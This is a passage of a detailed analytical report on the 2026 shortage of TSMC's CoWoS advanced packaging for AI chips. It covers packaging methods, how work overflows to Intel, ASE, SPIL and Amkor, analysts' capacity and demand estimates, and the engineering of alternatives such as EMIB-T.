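# The overflow of TSMC's CoWoS packaging demand to Intel and Taiwanese firms in 2026

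## How AI chips are packaged and how work leaves TSMC

An AI accelerator, which trains and runs large AI models, is a package containing one or more processors surrounded by stacks of memory, joined so closely that they work almost as a single chip. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors for most accelerators. It also does most of the joining, using a method called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). Chipmakers call making circuits on silicon wafers the front end, and packaging and testing the finished chips the back end.

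In 2026 TSMC could not package chips as fast as it made them. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on 16 July, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He added that TSMC would welcome other firms taking on some of the work. Here, overflow means packaging work that TSMC lacks the capacity to do and that another firm does instead.

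Several kinds of firm contribute to one package. A chip designer such as Nvidia or AMD designs the processor and sells the product, but owns no chip factory. Cloud companies such as Google and Amazon also design accelerators for their own data centres, often with help from a firm such as Broadcom or MediaTek. Foundries make chips that others have designed. TSMC is the largest, and Samsung, Intel and Taiwan's UMC also sell foundry services. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory chips, and substrate makers supply the board at the base of the package. Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test firms (OSATs) package and test chips for other companies. The important ones for CoWoS-type work are ASE of Taiwan, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor of the United States. The overflow is possible only because the processor, the memory and the layer that connects them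 can each come from a different company, an arrangement AnandTech's *3DFabric* described in 2020.

### From finished wafer to finished package

Processors reach the back end as many identical copies on a round silicon wafer 300 mm across. Test equipment touches each copy with fine probes and records which ones work. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies, and the plant keeps the working ones. The HBM arrives from the memory maker already stacked.

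In the original version of CoWoS, the processor and memory sit on a silicon interposer, a thin layer of wiring between the chips and the substrate. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes how a foundry makes one. The foundry etches deep, narrow holes partway through a blank silicon wafer, insulates them and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias will later carry power and signals down to the substrate. The foundry then builds several layers of copper wiring over the vias and adds an array of tiny copper pillars capped with solder. The interposer has no transistors, so it is far simpler than a processor, but making it still takes front-end equipment. As Patel and colleagues noted, OSATs therefore had to buy their silicon interposers from a foundry such as UMC.

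The next stage is chip-on-wafer, or CoW. A machine places the good processors and HBM stacks face down on the uncut interposer wafer, and an oven melts the solder to attach them. Resin fills the gaps under the chips, and more resin encases them. The plant polishes the top, turns the wafer over, and grinds the interposer down to about 100 micrometres (µm), exposing the copper vias on the back.

The next step is on-substrate, which news reports abbreviate as oS or WoS. The plant puts larger solder bumps on the back of the interposer wafer, cuts the wafer into individual units, and solders each unit to its substrate. The whole package then goes through a final test, which can also hold up production. Wei said in July that some customers' products now needed more testers, that testers were in short supply, and that TSMC was having to spend more of its capital budget on testing.

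A mistake late in this sequence is expensive because the package already contains a working processor and several working HBM stacks. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, pointed out in July 2024 that the memory can't be recovered from a failed package. Yield, the share of units that work, therefore matters a lot in the choice of packager. TSMC reported yields above 98% on its largest packages in volume production, according to *Advanced Packaging* (2026) by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. A newcomer at, say, 90% would scrap five times as many packages. So a customer short of HBM might sensibly wait for TSMC even when another firm has spare capacity.

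### Fine wiring and the three kinds of CoWoS

HBM is fast mainly because it has many data connections. Each stack has 1,024 in generations before HBM4 and 2,048 in HBM4, compared with 64 on an ordinary memory module. Each connection needs its own path to the processor.

*HexaMesh* (2022), a paper on arranging many small chips in one package, lists the spacing of different kinds of joint. Solder balls between a package and a circuit board are 500 to 1,000 µm apart, bumps between a chip and a substrate are 150 to 200 µm apart, and micro-bumps between a chip and an interposer are 30 to 60 µm apart. On a square grid, 1,024 connections would take up at least 256 mm² as solder balls, at least 23 mm² as substrate bumps, and between 1 and 4 mm² as micro-bumps.

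The wires have to be just as fine. *Occamy* (2025) gives the dimensions for a real 432-core processor with two HBM stacks on a silicon interposer. The wires to the memory are 2.5 µm wide and repeat every 4.1 µm, yet they fill nearly all the space on their layers. The designers kept each one shorter than 4.9 mm. *PlaceIT* (2025) puts the usual limit for such links at 2 to 4 mm, depending on the data rate and bump spacing. The memory therefore has to sit right against the processor, and adding more memory takes more processor edge and a larger interposer.

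The three versions of CoWoS differ mainly in size. CoWoS-S, in production since 2012, uses a single piece of silicon as its interposer. This allows very dense wiring throughout, but large, thin pieces of silicon are costly and tend to warp. According to its *CoWoS* product page, TSMC limits CoWoS-S interposers to about 2,700 mm² and recommends the other two versions for larger sizes.

CoWoS-R, in volume production since 2023, replaces the silicon with copper wiring in layers of polymer. Its finest wires are 2 µm wide and 2 µm apart. Silicon allows finer wiring, but this is close to what the memory wires in *Occamy* needed. The polymer also bends a little, which protects the solder joints when the chip and substrate heat up and expand by different amounts.

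CoWoS-L is a compromise between the other two versions. Its interposer is mostly polymer and moulding resin, with small silicon bridges only where two chips have to exchange a lot of data. TSMC presented this design in its annual report for 2022 as a way past the size limit of a silicon interposer. Volume production began in 2024, and TSMC said in its annual report for 2025 that several products with larger interposers would follow in 2026. According to *谁在抢CoWoS？* ("Who is fighting over CoWoS?"), published by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in July 2026, Nvidia uses CoWoS-L for its Blackwell and Rubin accelerators, CoWoS-R for its Vera CPU, and CoWoS-S for network switch chips.

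The move away from whole silicon interposers presumably helps TSMC's rivals, because a packager that works with polymer needs a foundry only for the small bridges, or not at all. 华尔街见闻 reports that ASE, SPIL and Amkor are concentrating their new capacity on the L and R types. The main alternatives also avoid a whole silicon interposer. Intel's EMIB-T puts the bridges in the substrate itself, while ASE's FOCoS and SPIL's FOEB build on polymer wiring.

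### Why larger packages use up capacity

The industry measures package size in reticles. A reticle is the mask through which a lithography machine projects a circuit pattern, and the machine can expose at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², at once. This limits the size of a single processor, but an interposer can be larger because the foundry can join several exposures side by side.

TSMC's interposers have grown quickly. The company's chronicle lists an AI training chip at 1.5 reticles in 2019 and a 2-reticle interposer, developed with Broadcom, in 2020. CoWoS-L started at 3.5 reticles in 2024. TrendForce reported that by August 2026 the 5.5-reticle size was in volume production and TSMC expected to pass 14 reticles by 2029. Wei said on the company's October call that sizes of 9 and 14 reticles were in development, according to 张's *台积电法说会* ("TSMC's earnings call").

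CoWoS capacity, however, is usually measured in wafers per month, meaning the number of interposer wafers a plant can process monthly. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Dividing that by the area of one interposer gives the maximum number that could fit. The real number is lower because rectangular interposers leave gaps at the wafer's round edge. The table gives this maximum and a rough estimate that assumes square interposers in straight rows and an unused 3 mm rim. Real interposers are often oblong, so actual counts will differ somewhat.

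| Interposer | Area | Ceiling per wafer, by area | Squares that fit on a wafer | Squares that fit on a 310 mm panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 2,830 mm² | 24 | 17 | 25 |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,720 mm² | 14 | 10 | 16 |
| 9 reticles | 7,720 mm² | 9 | 5 | 9 |

If a plant doubles its wafers per month while its customers move from 3.3-reticle to 5.5-reticle interposers, it will turn out less than a fifth more packages. Computing power can grow faster than the number of packages, because a larger interposer has room for more memory stacks and processor chips (TrendForce, 2023). In the rough layout, a wafer carries about 56 reticles' worth of interposer at the 3.3-reticle size and 55 at the 5.5-reticle size, so almost nothing is lost. At 9 reticles the figure drops to 45, because more of the round wafer is wasted.

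That waste is a good reason to replace round wafers, and TSMC plans to do so with CoPoS, a method that uses square panels of 310 by 310 mm. A panel has only about a third more area than a wafer, but in the same layout it holds 81 reticles' worth of the largest interposers instead of 45. TrendForce (2026) expects pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028, too late to relieve the 2026 shortage.

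### Three ways for work to leave TSMC

News reports use words like "outsourcing" and "overflow" for three different arrangements. The OSAT or Intel may do much the same work in each, but the arrangements differ in who places the order and how much of the business TSMC keeps.

| Arrangement | Who pays the outside packager | What TSMC keeps | What TSMC gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcontracting | TSMC | The wafer sale and the packaging order | Its profit on the step it hands over |
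| Outside packaging of TSMC wafers | The chip designer or cloud company | The wafer sale | All packaging revenue from that product |
| Full departure | The chip designer or cloud company | At most a few of the chips in the package | Wafer revenue as well as packaging revenue |

TSMC was subcontracting CoWoS work before the AI boom. Ho and Ke reported in November 2021, in *TSMC outsources part of CoWoS packaging production to OSATs*, that TSMC was giving some of this work to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, mostly for customised products in small volumes. According to TrendForce, TSMC outsourced the lower-margin on-substrate step but for years kept the high-margin chip-on-wafer step, until demand forced it to outsource some of that too. By October 2024, SPIL and Amkor had both taken on chip-on-wafer work, according to Li in *TSMC's go-to partner for AI demand*.

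TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) suggests that TSMC will subcontract much more. The August article cites the Korean newspaper ETNews, whose unnamed sources said that TSMC had decided to expand its chip-on-wafer subcontracting, until then limited in volume, to ASE and other OSATs. The OSATs were reportedly already ordering equipment for new lines. If this is right, TSMC is giving up more profit by subcontracting, because the work now includes the profitable step. TSMC would still hold the order and deal with the customer. *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand* (Wang, 2026) reported in June that TSMC had a ten-year agreement with Amkor on packaging in Arizona. This is probably subcontracting too, since TSMC itself signed the agreement.

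Adding up companies' capacity can also count subcontracted work twice, because a package that SPIL assembles for TSMC can appear in the output estimates for both.

This is easily confused with outside packaging, in which chip designers buy finished wafers from TSMC and have another company package them. The same TrendForce article relays a separate claim about such a scheme from the Taiwanese outlet Mirror Daily, which also cites unnamed sources. Chip designers would send the wafers straight to ASE or SPIL, which would carry out the whole CoWoS-type process. The two firms were reportedly building their own chip-on-wafer lines for this, with backing from customers such as AMD. The sources stressed that the chip designers had proposed the scheme and that TSMC was not leading it. AMD's Venice server CPU seems to be an early case, since 华尔街见闻 says AMD relies mainly on ASE, SPIL and Amkor to package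 it. A processor that TSMC makes and Intel packages with EMIB-T would also fall into this category.

On paper this costs TSMC more than subcontracting does, but Wei said in July that it was welcome. If packaging is the main bottleneck, TSMC might not otherwise have sold the wafers that other firms package, and wafers are the larger part of its business. It also had no capacity to earn the packaging revenue it forgoes. AnandTech's *TSMC*, an October 2023 article, had already reported that the company wanted OSATs to install similar tools and offer packaging compatible with TSMC-made chips.

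The argument depends on the shortage, though, and on TSMC having wafers to spare for the outside packagers. A customer that has spent the time and money to qualify a product at ASE or Intel may well stay there after TSMC has caught up with demand, and TSMC would then lose revenue it could have had.

Investors worry about full departure. On the July call, Haas Liu, an analyst at Bank of America, asked about growing competition from EMIB-T, and TSMC's head of investor relations restated the question as whether packaging could be a gateway to the wafer business. Wei answered that front end and back end were "two different things", and that otherwise ASE would be a front-end competitor too. His point is fair for ASE, which does not run a leading-edge foundry, but much less convincing for Intel, which runs one and can offer a packaging customer both services.

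Wei made a better argument earlier in the call. He said a customer needs about five years to change foundries, because it has to learn the new technology, build test chips and wait for capacity. So a company that gave Intel only its packaging in 2026, and liked the result, might not get large volumes of Intel-made wafers until after 2030. An absence of wafer losses in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that packaging losses will never lead to them.

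Some work leaves TSMC because of package size rather than a shortage of capacity. In *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025), TrendForce expected cloud companies to move some of their own chips from CoWoS to EMIB because the packages they wanted were getting so large. These customers would have reason to leave even if TSMC had spare capacity, so TSMC could not win their orders back just by adding more.

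## The size of the shortage in company statements and analysts' estimates

Wei's remark on 16 July 2026 that tight packaging "limits my customers' growth" is the firmest evidence of the shortage, because he heads TSMC and was speaking on a recorded call with investors. He gave no figure. He was answering Arthur Lai of Macquarie, who had asked how TSMC would react to Intel's EMIB-T, so he was partly explaining why TSMC didn't mind a competitor. Later in the call he told another analyst that "the gap is bigger" in the back end, but didn't say whether he meant bigger than before or bigger than in the front end.

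Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank asked Wei about the shortage of wafers made with TSMC's 3-nanometre and newer processes. Sanders said he assumed that demand was 30 to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei said only that the gap was very big. Because the question was about wafers, neither Sanders's range nor Wei's answer is an estimate of the packaging shortage.

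Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked how much TSMC was spending on packaging alone. The company reports packaging together with testing, mask making and other items, which make up 10 to 20% of a 2026 capital budget of $60–64 billion, or between $6 billion and $12.8 billion. Wei said he could not be more specific because TSMC moves money to whichever tools are limiting production. He also said that part of the increase in the budget since January came from higher tool prices. Nobody outside the company can calculate a number of wafers from these spending figures.

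TSMC had been just as guarded nine months earlier. On its October 2025 call, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*, management described both front-end and back-end capacity for AI as very tight and declined to give a CoWoS figure for 2026. The capacity figures in circulation therefore come from analysts, equipment suppliers and the trade press.

### A shortage that began in 2023

TSMC's chairman acknowledged the limit in these terms in July 2026, but orders had started to move elsewhere well before then. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), published on 30 April, dates the CoWoS shortage to 2023, when demand for AI chips jumped, and says it has persisted despite TSMC's expansion. By April the shortage had spread to packaging equipment, substrates and materials. SPIL and Amkor were already gaining work as a result, and customers were also looking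 at Intel's EMIB and SPIL's FOEB.

TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked* (2025), published on 8 December, relays reports in two Taiwanese newspapers, the Economic Daily News and Commercial Times, that orders from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and MediaTek had filled both the CoWoS-L and CoWoS-S lines. TSMC had begun handing selected products, mainly ones with simpler wiring layers, to outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs). Large customers were also developing a second source themselves to avoid depending on one supplier.

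In March 2026 the market research firm IDC included the overflow in its industry-wide forecast. Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, attributed ASE's growth mainly to TSMC's continuing CoWoS shortfall and the rising share of work that TSMC was sending out. That outsourced work was mostly the on-substrate step and the testing of chips still on the wafer. On 12 July a story by Taiwan's Central News Agency on orders overflowing from TSMC named Intel, ASE, SPIL and two other Taiwanese back-end firms, Powertech and King Yuan Electronics, as beneficiaries. TrendForce's *TSMC Welcomes Intel’s EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026), written on the day of the call, presents Wei's comments as a response to growing speculation that Intel and Samsung would pick up TSMC's excess demand.

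SPIL and Amkor had both taken on chip-on-wafer work by October 2024, so the overflow was at least 21 months old when Wei spoke. Packaging revenue that an OSAT booked in early 2026, or even in 2025, may therefore be overflow. Anyone who measures the overflow only from July 2026 would count that earlier revenue as the firm's ordinary business.

Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported on 15 September that CoWoS was still in short supply late in the third quarter, as were TSMC's two most advanced processes in volume production, and that Nvidia and Apple held most of the capacity. On 28 October the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 reported in *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成？* ("Will TSMC raise CoWoS prices by 20%?") that the leading packaging firms were also full and that orders were passing to second-tier companies such as Orient Semiconductor Electronics and Greatek. These smaller firms may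 well be getting ordinary packaging that the leaders no longer have room for, so their gains are weak evidence about CoWoS-type work.

### Estimates of TSMC's capacity

CoWoS capacity grew from only about 10,000 wafers per month in 2022 to close to 70,000 in 2025, according to 华尔街见闻's July article. The December 2025 figures that TrendForce took from Commercial Times are slightly higher, at 75,000–80,000, with TSMC aiming for as many as 120,000–130,000 by the end of 2026.

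Estimates for later years are less well sourced. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, described the 200,000 figure on 10 July as market chatter. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage* (2026), published on 12 September, describes 260,000 by 2028 as a TSMC plan, but TSMC gave analysts no such figure in July. AsiaAI.FYI is a newsletter that uses AI to translate and summarise Asian news, in this case a report from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews.

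| Date | Source | Wafers per month at TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | TrendForce, from Commercial Times | 75,000–80,000 at the time; up to 120,000–130,000 by end-2026 |
| March 2026 | Zeng | Target raised to 125,000 |
| April 2026 | TrendForce | Growth of more than 60% by 2027 |
| 10 July 2026 | Chen | At least 200,000 in 2027 |
| July 2026 | 华尔街见闻 | 120,000–140,000 in 2026; 170,000 in 2027, or 200,000 by the end of that year in some plans |
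| 12 September 2026 | AsiaAI.FYI | 130,000 by end-2026; 260,000 by 2028 |

The estimates for the end of 2026 agree well, but their agreement is probably weaker evidence than it seems. Trade reporters and analysts talk to many of the same equipment makers, so several of the figures may come from the same source. Equipment makers know how many machines TSMC has ordered, but they know less about how quickly those machines will reach full output.

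TrendForce's 60% growth rate has no stated starting point. A 60% rise from 77,500 a month, the middle of the December range, gives 124,000, which other sources expect by the end of 2026. The same rise from 125,000 gives 200,000, which matches Chen's figure for 2027. I would not rely much on either reading, though the second fits the date better.

Delivery times limited how much the 2026 figure could still change. Chen reported lead times of at least seven to nine months for packaging tools and said TSMC had not yet decided how to divide its next orders among suppliers. A machine ordered in mid-July would arrive between February and April 2027, and TSMC would then have to install it and bring it up to full output. The tools that set capacity for the end of 2026 must therefore mostly have been on order by the spring, and Wei's larger July budget could do little to help customers that year.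 TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told analysts in July that he expected no bottlenecks in the expansion. On the October call, according to 张's transcript, TSMC conceded that equipment supply was tight but stressed that it had worked with its suppliers well in advance.

### Who wants the wafers

Morgan Stanley produced the most detailed demand estimate, based on research among suppliers. The estimate puts major customers' demand at about 1.38 million wafers in 2026 and 2.68 million in 2027, an increase of 94%. 华尔街见闻 published the breakdown in July.

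| Customer | 2026, thousand wafers | 2027, thousand wafers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780 | 1,222 | +57% |
| Broadcom | 300 | 484 | +61% |
| AMD | 130 | 530 | +308% |
| Amazon's chips (Annapurna and Alchip) | 88 | 126 | +43% |
| MediaTek | 40 | 180 | +350% |
| Marvell | 17 | 64 | +276% |
| GUC | 14 | 60 | +329% |
| Xilinx (owned by AMD) and Cisco | 15 | 16 | +7% |
| Total | 1,384 | 2,682 | +94% |

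The article rounds Nvidia's 2027 demand to 1.2 million, but the total implies 1,222,000, which also matches the increase of 442,000 given elsewhere in the article. Demand from the named customers adds up exactly to the 2026 total, so the estimate includes nothing for smaller users of CoWoS.

Google has no row in the table, although it is one of the largest users of CoWoS. Broadcom helps design some of Google's accelerators, called TPUs, and needs CoWoS for them and for its own network switch chips. MediaTek's demand comes mainly from another TPU. The Broadcom and MediaTek rows therefore depend partly on how many chips Google buys, and a change in Google's plans could move wafers from one row to the other without changing how many data centres anyone builds.

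Nvidia's share falls from 56% to about 46%, even though its demand grows by more than any other customer's. AMD accounts for most of the shift, and much of its growth comes from Venice, its new server CPU. Morgan Stanley expects CoWoS-type packaging of Venice to rise from 50,000 wafers in 2026 to 270,000 in 2027, enough for 6.75 million processors at 25 per wafer. AMD's line in the table probably includes these wafers, in which case Venice accounts for 220,000 of the 400,000 wafers that AMD adds in 2027. More than half of AMD's growth would then be for CPUs rather than accelerators, and most of that work would go to the outside packagers that handle Venice.

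Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reported on 26 August that Morgan Stanley still expected AMD to gain share and Nvidia to lose it in 2027 because of demand for processors that run AI agents. This time the forecast was about the allocation of TSMC's own packaging, which is slightly at odds with the July figures, where outside firms package most of AMD's new CPUs. Both can be true because AMD's accelerator business is growing too, but the split between TSMC and the outside packagers is less certain than the 270,000 figure implies.

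UBS forecasts somewhat lower totals of 1.307 million wafers in 2026 and 2.475 million in 2027. The two banks' forecasts are within about 8% of each other, which is close for forecasts of this kind, though the banks may be surveying the same suppliers.

### Working out the gap

Capacity estimates are monthly rates at a particular date, while the demand estimates cover a year, so comparing them requires an assumption about how capacity grew between those dates. If TSMC's capacity began 2026 at 77,500 wafers per month and rose steadily to 125,000 by December, it would average 101,250 a month, or about 1.2 million wafers over the year. Morgan Stanley's demand figure is about 169,000 wafers higher, so TSMC would fall 12% short of demand.

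The answer is sensitive to the assumptions, and most of all to the timing of the new capacity:

| Assumed path of TSMC's capacity in 2026 | Wafers in the year | Shortfall against 1.384 million |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise, 77,500 to 125,000 | 1.22 million | 12% |
| Steady rise, 75,000 to 120,000 | 1.17 million | 15% |
| Steady rise, 80,000 to 130,000 | 1.26 million | 9% |
| No growth until July, then a steady rise to 125,000 | 1.07 million | 23% |
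| Steady rise to 125,000 by the end of June, then level | 1.36 million | 2% |

Every row except the last shows a substantial shortage, and the last is hard to reconcile with Wei's comments in July or Chen's report in September. A late ramp is more plausible, given the long wait for tools.

Supply-chain sources told 华尔街见闻 in July that supply was about 20% short and that the gap would narrow to about 10% by the end of the year. On the steady path, TSMC had capacity for about 101,000 wafers per month in July. If that was 20% less than customers wanted, they wanted about 127,000, roughly a tenth more than Morgan Stanley's average for the year. This is only a rough check, but the two estimates are compatible.

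A bigger problem with the 12% shortfall is that it compares worldwide demand with TSMC's capacity alone, although the demand appears to include packages that other companies make. Excluding the 50,000 Venice wafers cuts the shortfall to 9%, and counting the other packagers' capacity eliminates it. UBS expects the whole industry's capacity to reach 160,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026. Even if TSMC's 77,500 wafers per month had been the only capacity at the start of the year, a steady rise to 160,000 would yield 1.43 million wafers over the year, more than either bank says customers need.

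The figures show enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, yet TSMC's chairman said that packaging was holding his customers back. The capacity figures may be too high. A new line at an OSAT counts as capacity once the machines are running, but Nvidia can't use it for an accelerator until it has qualified the process, and poor early yields would waste some of the wafers. Analysts may also have counted some subcontracted work twice. The demand figures might be too low, because suppliers see the orders that customers place, and a customer that knows it can get only 100,000 wafers may not order 130,000.

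For 2027, too, the same demand estimate can imply a large shortage or near balance, depending on how much capacity is expected from packagers outside TSMC. 华尔街见闻 cites an unnamed institution's estimate that the shortage could be about 700,000 wafers that year, more than 30%. UBS's demand figure implies a similar shortage of 705,000 wafers if TSMC is the only supplier and its capacity grows steadily from 125,000 to 170,000 wafers a month, enough to process 1.77 million over the year. But UBS also expects the whole industry's capacity to grow from 160,000 to 250,000 wafers a month during 2027. If that growth is steady, the industry could process 2.46 million wafers, within 1% of UBS's demand figure.

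### Why the orders add up to too much

Customers' own forecasts are another source of uncertainty. On the July call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked how TSMC decides how much capacity to build. Wei said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but that all the truths put together were "not a truth". He said each chief executive brings TSMC an aggressive number because a chief executive's job is to be aggressive.

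Honest forecasts can add up to more than the actual demand. If a cloud company has room for 100,000 more accelerators, Nvidia and the firm designing the cloud company's own chip may both expect to win the order. Each then asks TSMC for enough packaging to make 100,000 chips, although the cloud company has room for only half of the combined total.

A shortage also gives customers reasons to ask for more than they expect to use. If TSMC gives everyone four-fifths of what they request, a customer that needs 100 wafers has to request 125 to get them. A customer might also reserve capacity for the same product at both TSMC and ASE, then cancel whichever it doesn't need. Wei did not accuse any customer of doing this. Customers clearly benefit from booking early, however. TrendForce reported in April that Nvidia had anticipated the shortage and secured wafers, packaging, memory and substrate materials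 ahead of its rivals, while delays in obtaining key components had held back Google's products. According to 华尔街见闻, chip designers now negotiate for CoWoS more than a year in advance.

If customers overstated their 2026 needs by just 14%, the 12% shortfall on the steady path would disappear.

TSMC tries to correct for this. Wei said in July that the company compares customers' requests with its own assessment of the market, talks to the cloud companies that buy from its customers, and checks the progress of AI data centres, down to the buildings and racks, so that chips don't end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to American sites to check construction and power supply. In 张's account of that call, Wei said the results were good and the cloud companies were well prepared.

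These checks guard fairly well against orders for data centres that nobody will finish. They are less useful for working out how much demand comes from each chip designer, because a half-built data centre with a power connection looks the same whether it will hold Nvidia's chips or Google's. TSMC also benefits when investors believe demand will last, so its reassurances deserve some caution. But Wei was describing a current limit when he said that packaging held back his customers' growth, and he said it on the same call where he explained why he marks down their forecasts. Over-ordering is therefore a good reason to doubt the 2027 totals, but less reason to doubt that packaging was short in July 2026.

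Prices could provide a better test than customers' forecasts, which cost them nothing to make. On 27 October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a TrendForce report, based on supply-chain sources and local media, that TSMC might charge up to 20% more for CoWoS. TSMC had not confirmed it. If customers accepted the increase and kept their orders, that would be fairly good evidence that they needed the capacity. It would not be conclusive, because the report also cited longer waits for equipment as a cause, and a company that earns a large profit on each accelerator could pay the higher price and still be ordering too many.

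## Engineering evidence on the alternatives to CoWoS

Spare capacity at another packager helps a chip designer only if that packager can connect HBM to a large processor about as well as TSMC does. The main candidates are Intel's EMIB-T, ASE's FOCoS and SPIL's FOEB. Intel has published far more about its method than the others. It presented 12 papers at the 2026 Electronic Components and Technology Conference (ECTC), the leading research meeting on packaging, while TSMC presented three, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC et al., 2026), a review by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Most of the public numbers on EMIB-T therefore come from Intel's measurements or simulations of its own test packages.

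### How EMIB works

EMIB, short for embedded multi-die interconnect bridge, does without an interposer. It puts the fine wiring inside the substrate, only where two chips meet.

Intel's *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology* (2025) describes how an EMIB package is built. The substrate maker builds the substrate from alternating layers of copper and insulation. Wherever two chips will sit side by side, it makes a shallow cavity, glues in a small silicon bridge, and covers the bridge with more insulation and copper. Tiny copper connections lead from the bridge to the surface. The assembly plant then bonds the chips face down on the finished substrate, with the edges of neighbouring chips overlapping the two ends of a bridge. A signal passes down from one chip, along the bridge and up into the other.

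The bumps under each chip are close together only above a bridge. Elsewhere they can be further apart, because they carry power and slower signals straight into the substrate. One Intel test package at ECTC combined bump spacings of 110, 55 and 36 µm. With a full silicon interposer, all power and external signals must pass through the silicon.

Intel has made EMIB in volume since 2017. It says that assembly follows the standard process for mounting chips on a substrate, that yields are comparable to those of an ordinary package of equal complexity, and that only the substrate is manufactured differently. Much of the difficulty therefore moves from the assembly plant to the substrate maker, and Intel does not have to do the assembly itself. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) reported that Tien Wu, ASE's chief operating officer, said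 ASE could buy the substrates and handle assembly and final testing for EMIB-T customers.

### What EMIB-T adds

In older versions of EMIB, current can rise straight through the substrate to most of the chip, but the bridge blocks that path, so current near it has to come in from the side. The longer path has more resistance, which lowers the voltage reaching the part of the chip that drives its memory connections. EMIB-T adds through-silicon vias, which carry current straight up through the bridge. According to Intel, this cuts the voltage loss by 68 to 80%.

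HBM4 makes this more important. It has twice as many data connections as HBM3, and the circuits that drive them need additional supply voltages. The wiring for those supplies leaves less room for the signals, so they are more crowded. The EMIB-T bridge that Intel showed has ten metal layers, four of which carry signals. Intel put the longest signal paths on the layers where the smallest share of their length would run through the most crowded region. That share is about 28% on one upper layer, compared with about 84% for the shorter paths on a lower layer.

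The bridge also contains capacitors, thin layers of metal and insulator that store a little charge close to the chip and steady its voltage when the chip suddenly draws more current. Intel reports that adding them to EMIB-T improves one standard measure of power-supply stability by more than 82%. The 68 to 80% figure compares EMIB-T with older EMIB, so neither figure compares EMIB-T with CoWoS. Ahmad and colleagues judge that TSMC is still ahead of Intel in several respects. It has already deployed capacitors etched deep into silicon, and it is further along with voltage regulators inside the package and with bridges that contain working circuits.

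Intel also simulated the connection to HBM4E, the faster successor to HBM4. At 12 gigabits per second (Gb/s), each bit lasts 83 picoseconds, and the simulated receiver could read it cleanly for about 67% of that time, or 72.5% with a simple circuit that reduces interference from the previous bit. With a modest change to the electrical load at the chip's pads, this share stayed above 60% at speeds up to 16 Gb/s. At 12 Gb/s each, a stack's 2,048 connections would deliver about 3.1 terabytes per second. The results suggest that the design is sound, but a simulation can't show how many real packages will reach those speeds.

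At an online press briefing on 4 December 2026, Seok-Hee Lee, who runs Intel's advanced packaging and used to head the memory maker SK hynix, said Intel had validated HBM from three manufacturers for its largest package. 권 (2026), in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* ("Intel: HBM from three memory makers validated, full EMIB-T production in 2027"), took these to be Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, a safe inference since they are the three big suppliers. At the Hot Chips conference in August, SK hynix had described work on fitting its HBM to EMIB and all three kinds of CoWoS, according to Design & Reuse's *SK Hynix Next-Gen HBM Memory to Use Intel EMIB-T Packaging* (2026).

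Validation with all three makers' HBM removes one reason to refuse EMIB-T, since a customer could hardly choose a package that worked with only one supplier's memory while HBM was scarce. But an industry standard already fixes the connections on an HBM stack, so a competent design would generally be expected to work with all three. The validation also applies only to a class of package. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) points out that each finished accelerator still has to pass its own electrical and thermal tests with the memory its designer picks.

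### FOCoS and FOEB

ASE's FOCoS (fan-out chip on substrate) keeps the interposer but makes it from copper wiring in polymer. In one version, ASE builds the wiring layers on a temporary carrier, bonds the chips to them, encases the chips in resin, removes the carrier and mounts the assembly on a substrate. In another, it encases the chips first, then builds the wiring on their undersides. The number of wiring layers has grown from three or six to as many as 12, according to TrendForce. The FOCoS-Bridge variant adds small silicon bridges for the densest connections.

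SPIL's FOEB (fan-out embedded bridge) also places silicon bridges among polymer wiring layers, which is almost the same structure as CoWoS-L. The ASE group's bridge methods are therefore closer than EMIB-T to CoWoS-L, TSMC's main product for AI accelerators.

ASE's published density figures are hard to compare with Intel's bump spacings. ASE claims about 50 times the connection density of a traditional package for FOCoS, and more than 200 times for FOCoS-Bridge. Bumps in a traditional package are 150 to 200 µm apart, so a 200-fold increase in bumps per square millimetre would put them 11 to 14 µm apart, far closer than the spacings Intel is only now testing. ASE is presumably counting wires instead of bumps.

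SPIL and Intel had a joint paper at ECTC on an extra memory chip inside an FOEB package that takes little energy to read and write. Intel Foundry lists the paper among its collaborations in *Packaging Technologies Redefine AI And HPC Scalability Limits At ECTC 2026*, its own summary of its conference work, published by Semiconductor Engineering. The paper isn't evidence about very large accelerators, so customers will have to judge ASE and SPIL's ability to package those mainly by the products they ship.

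### Wiring density and redesign effort

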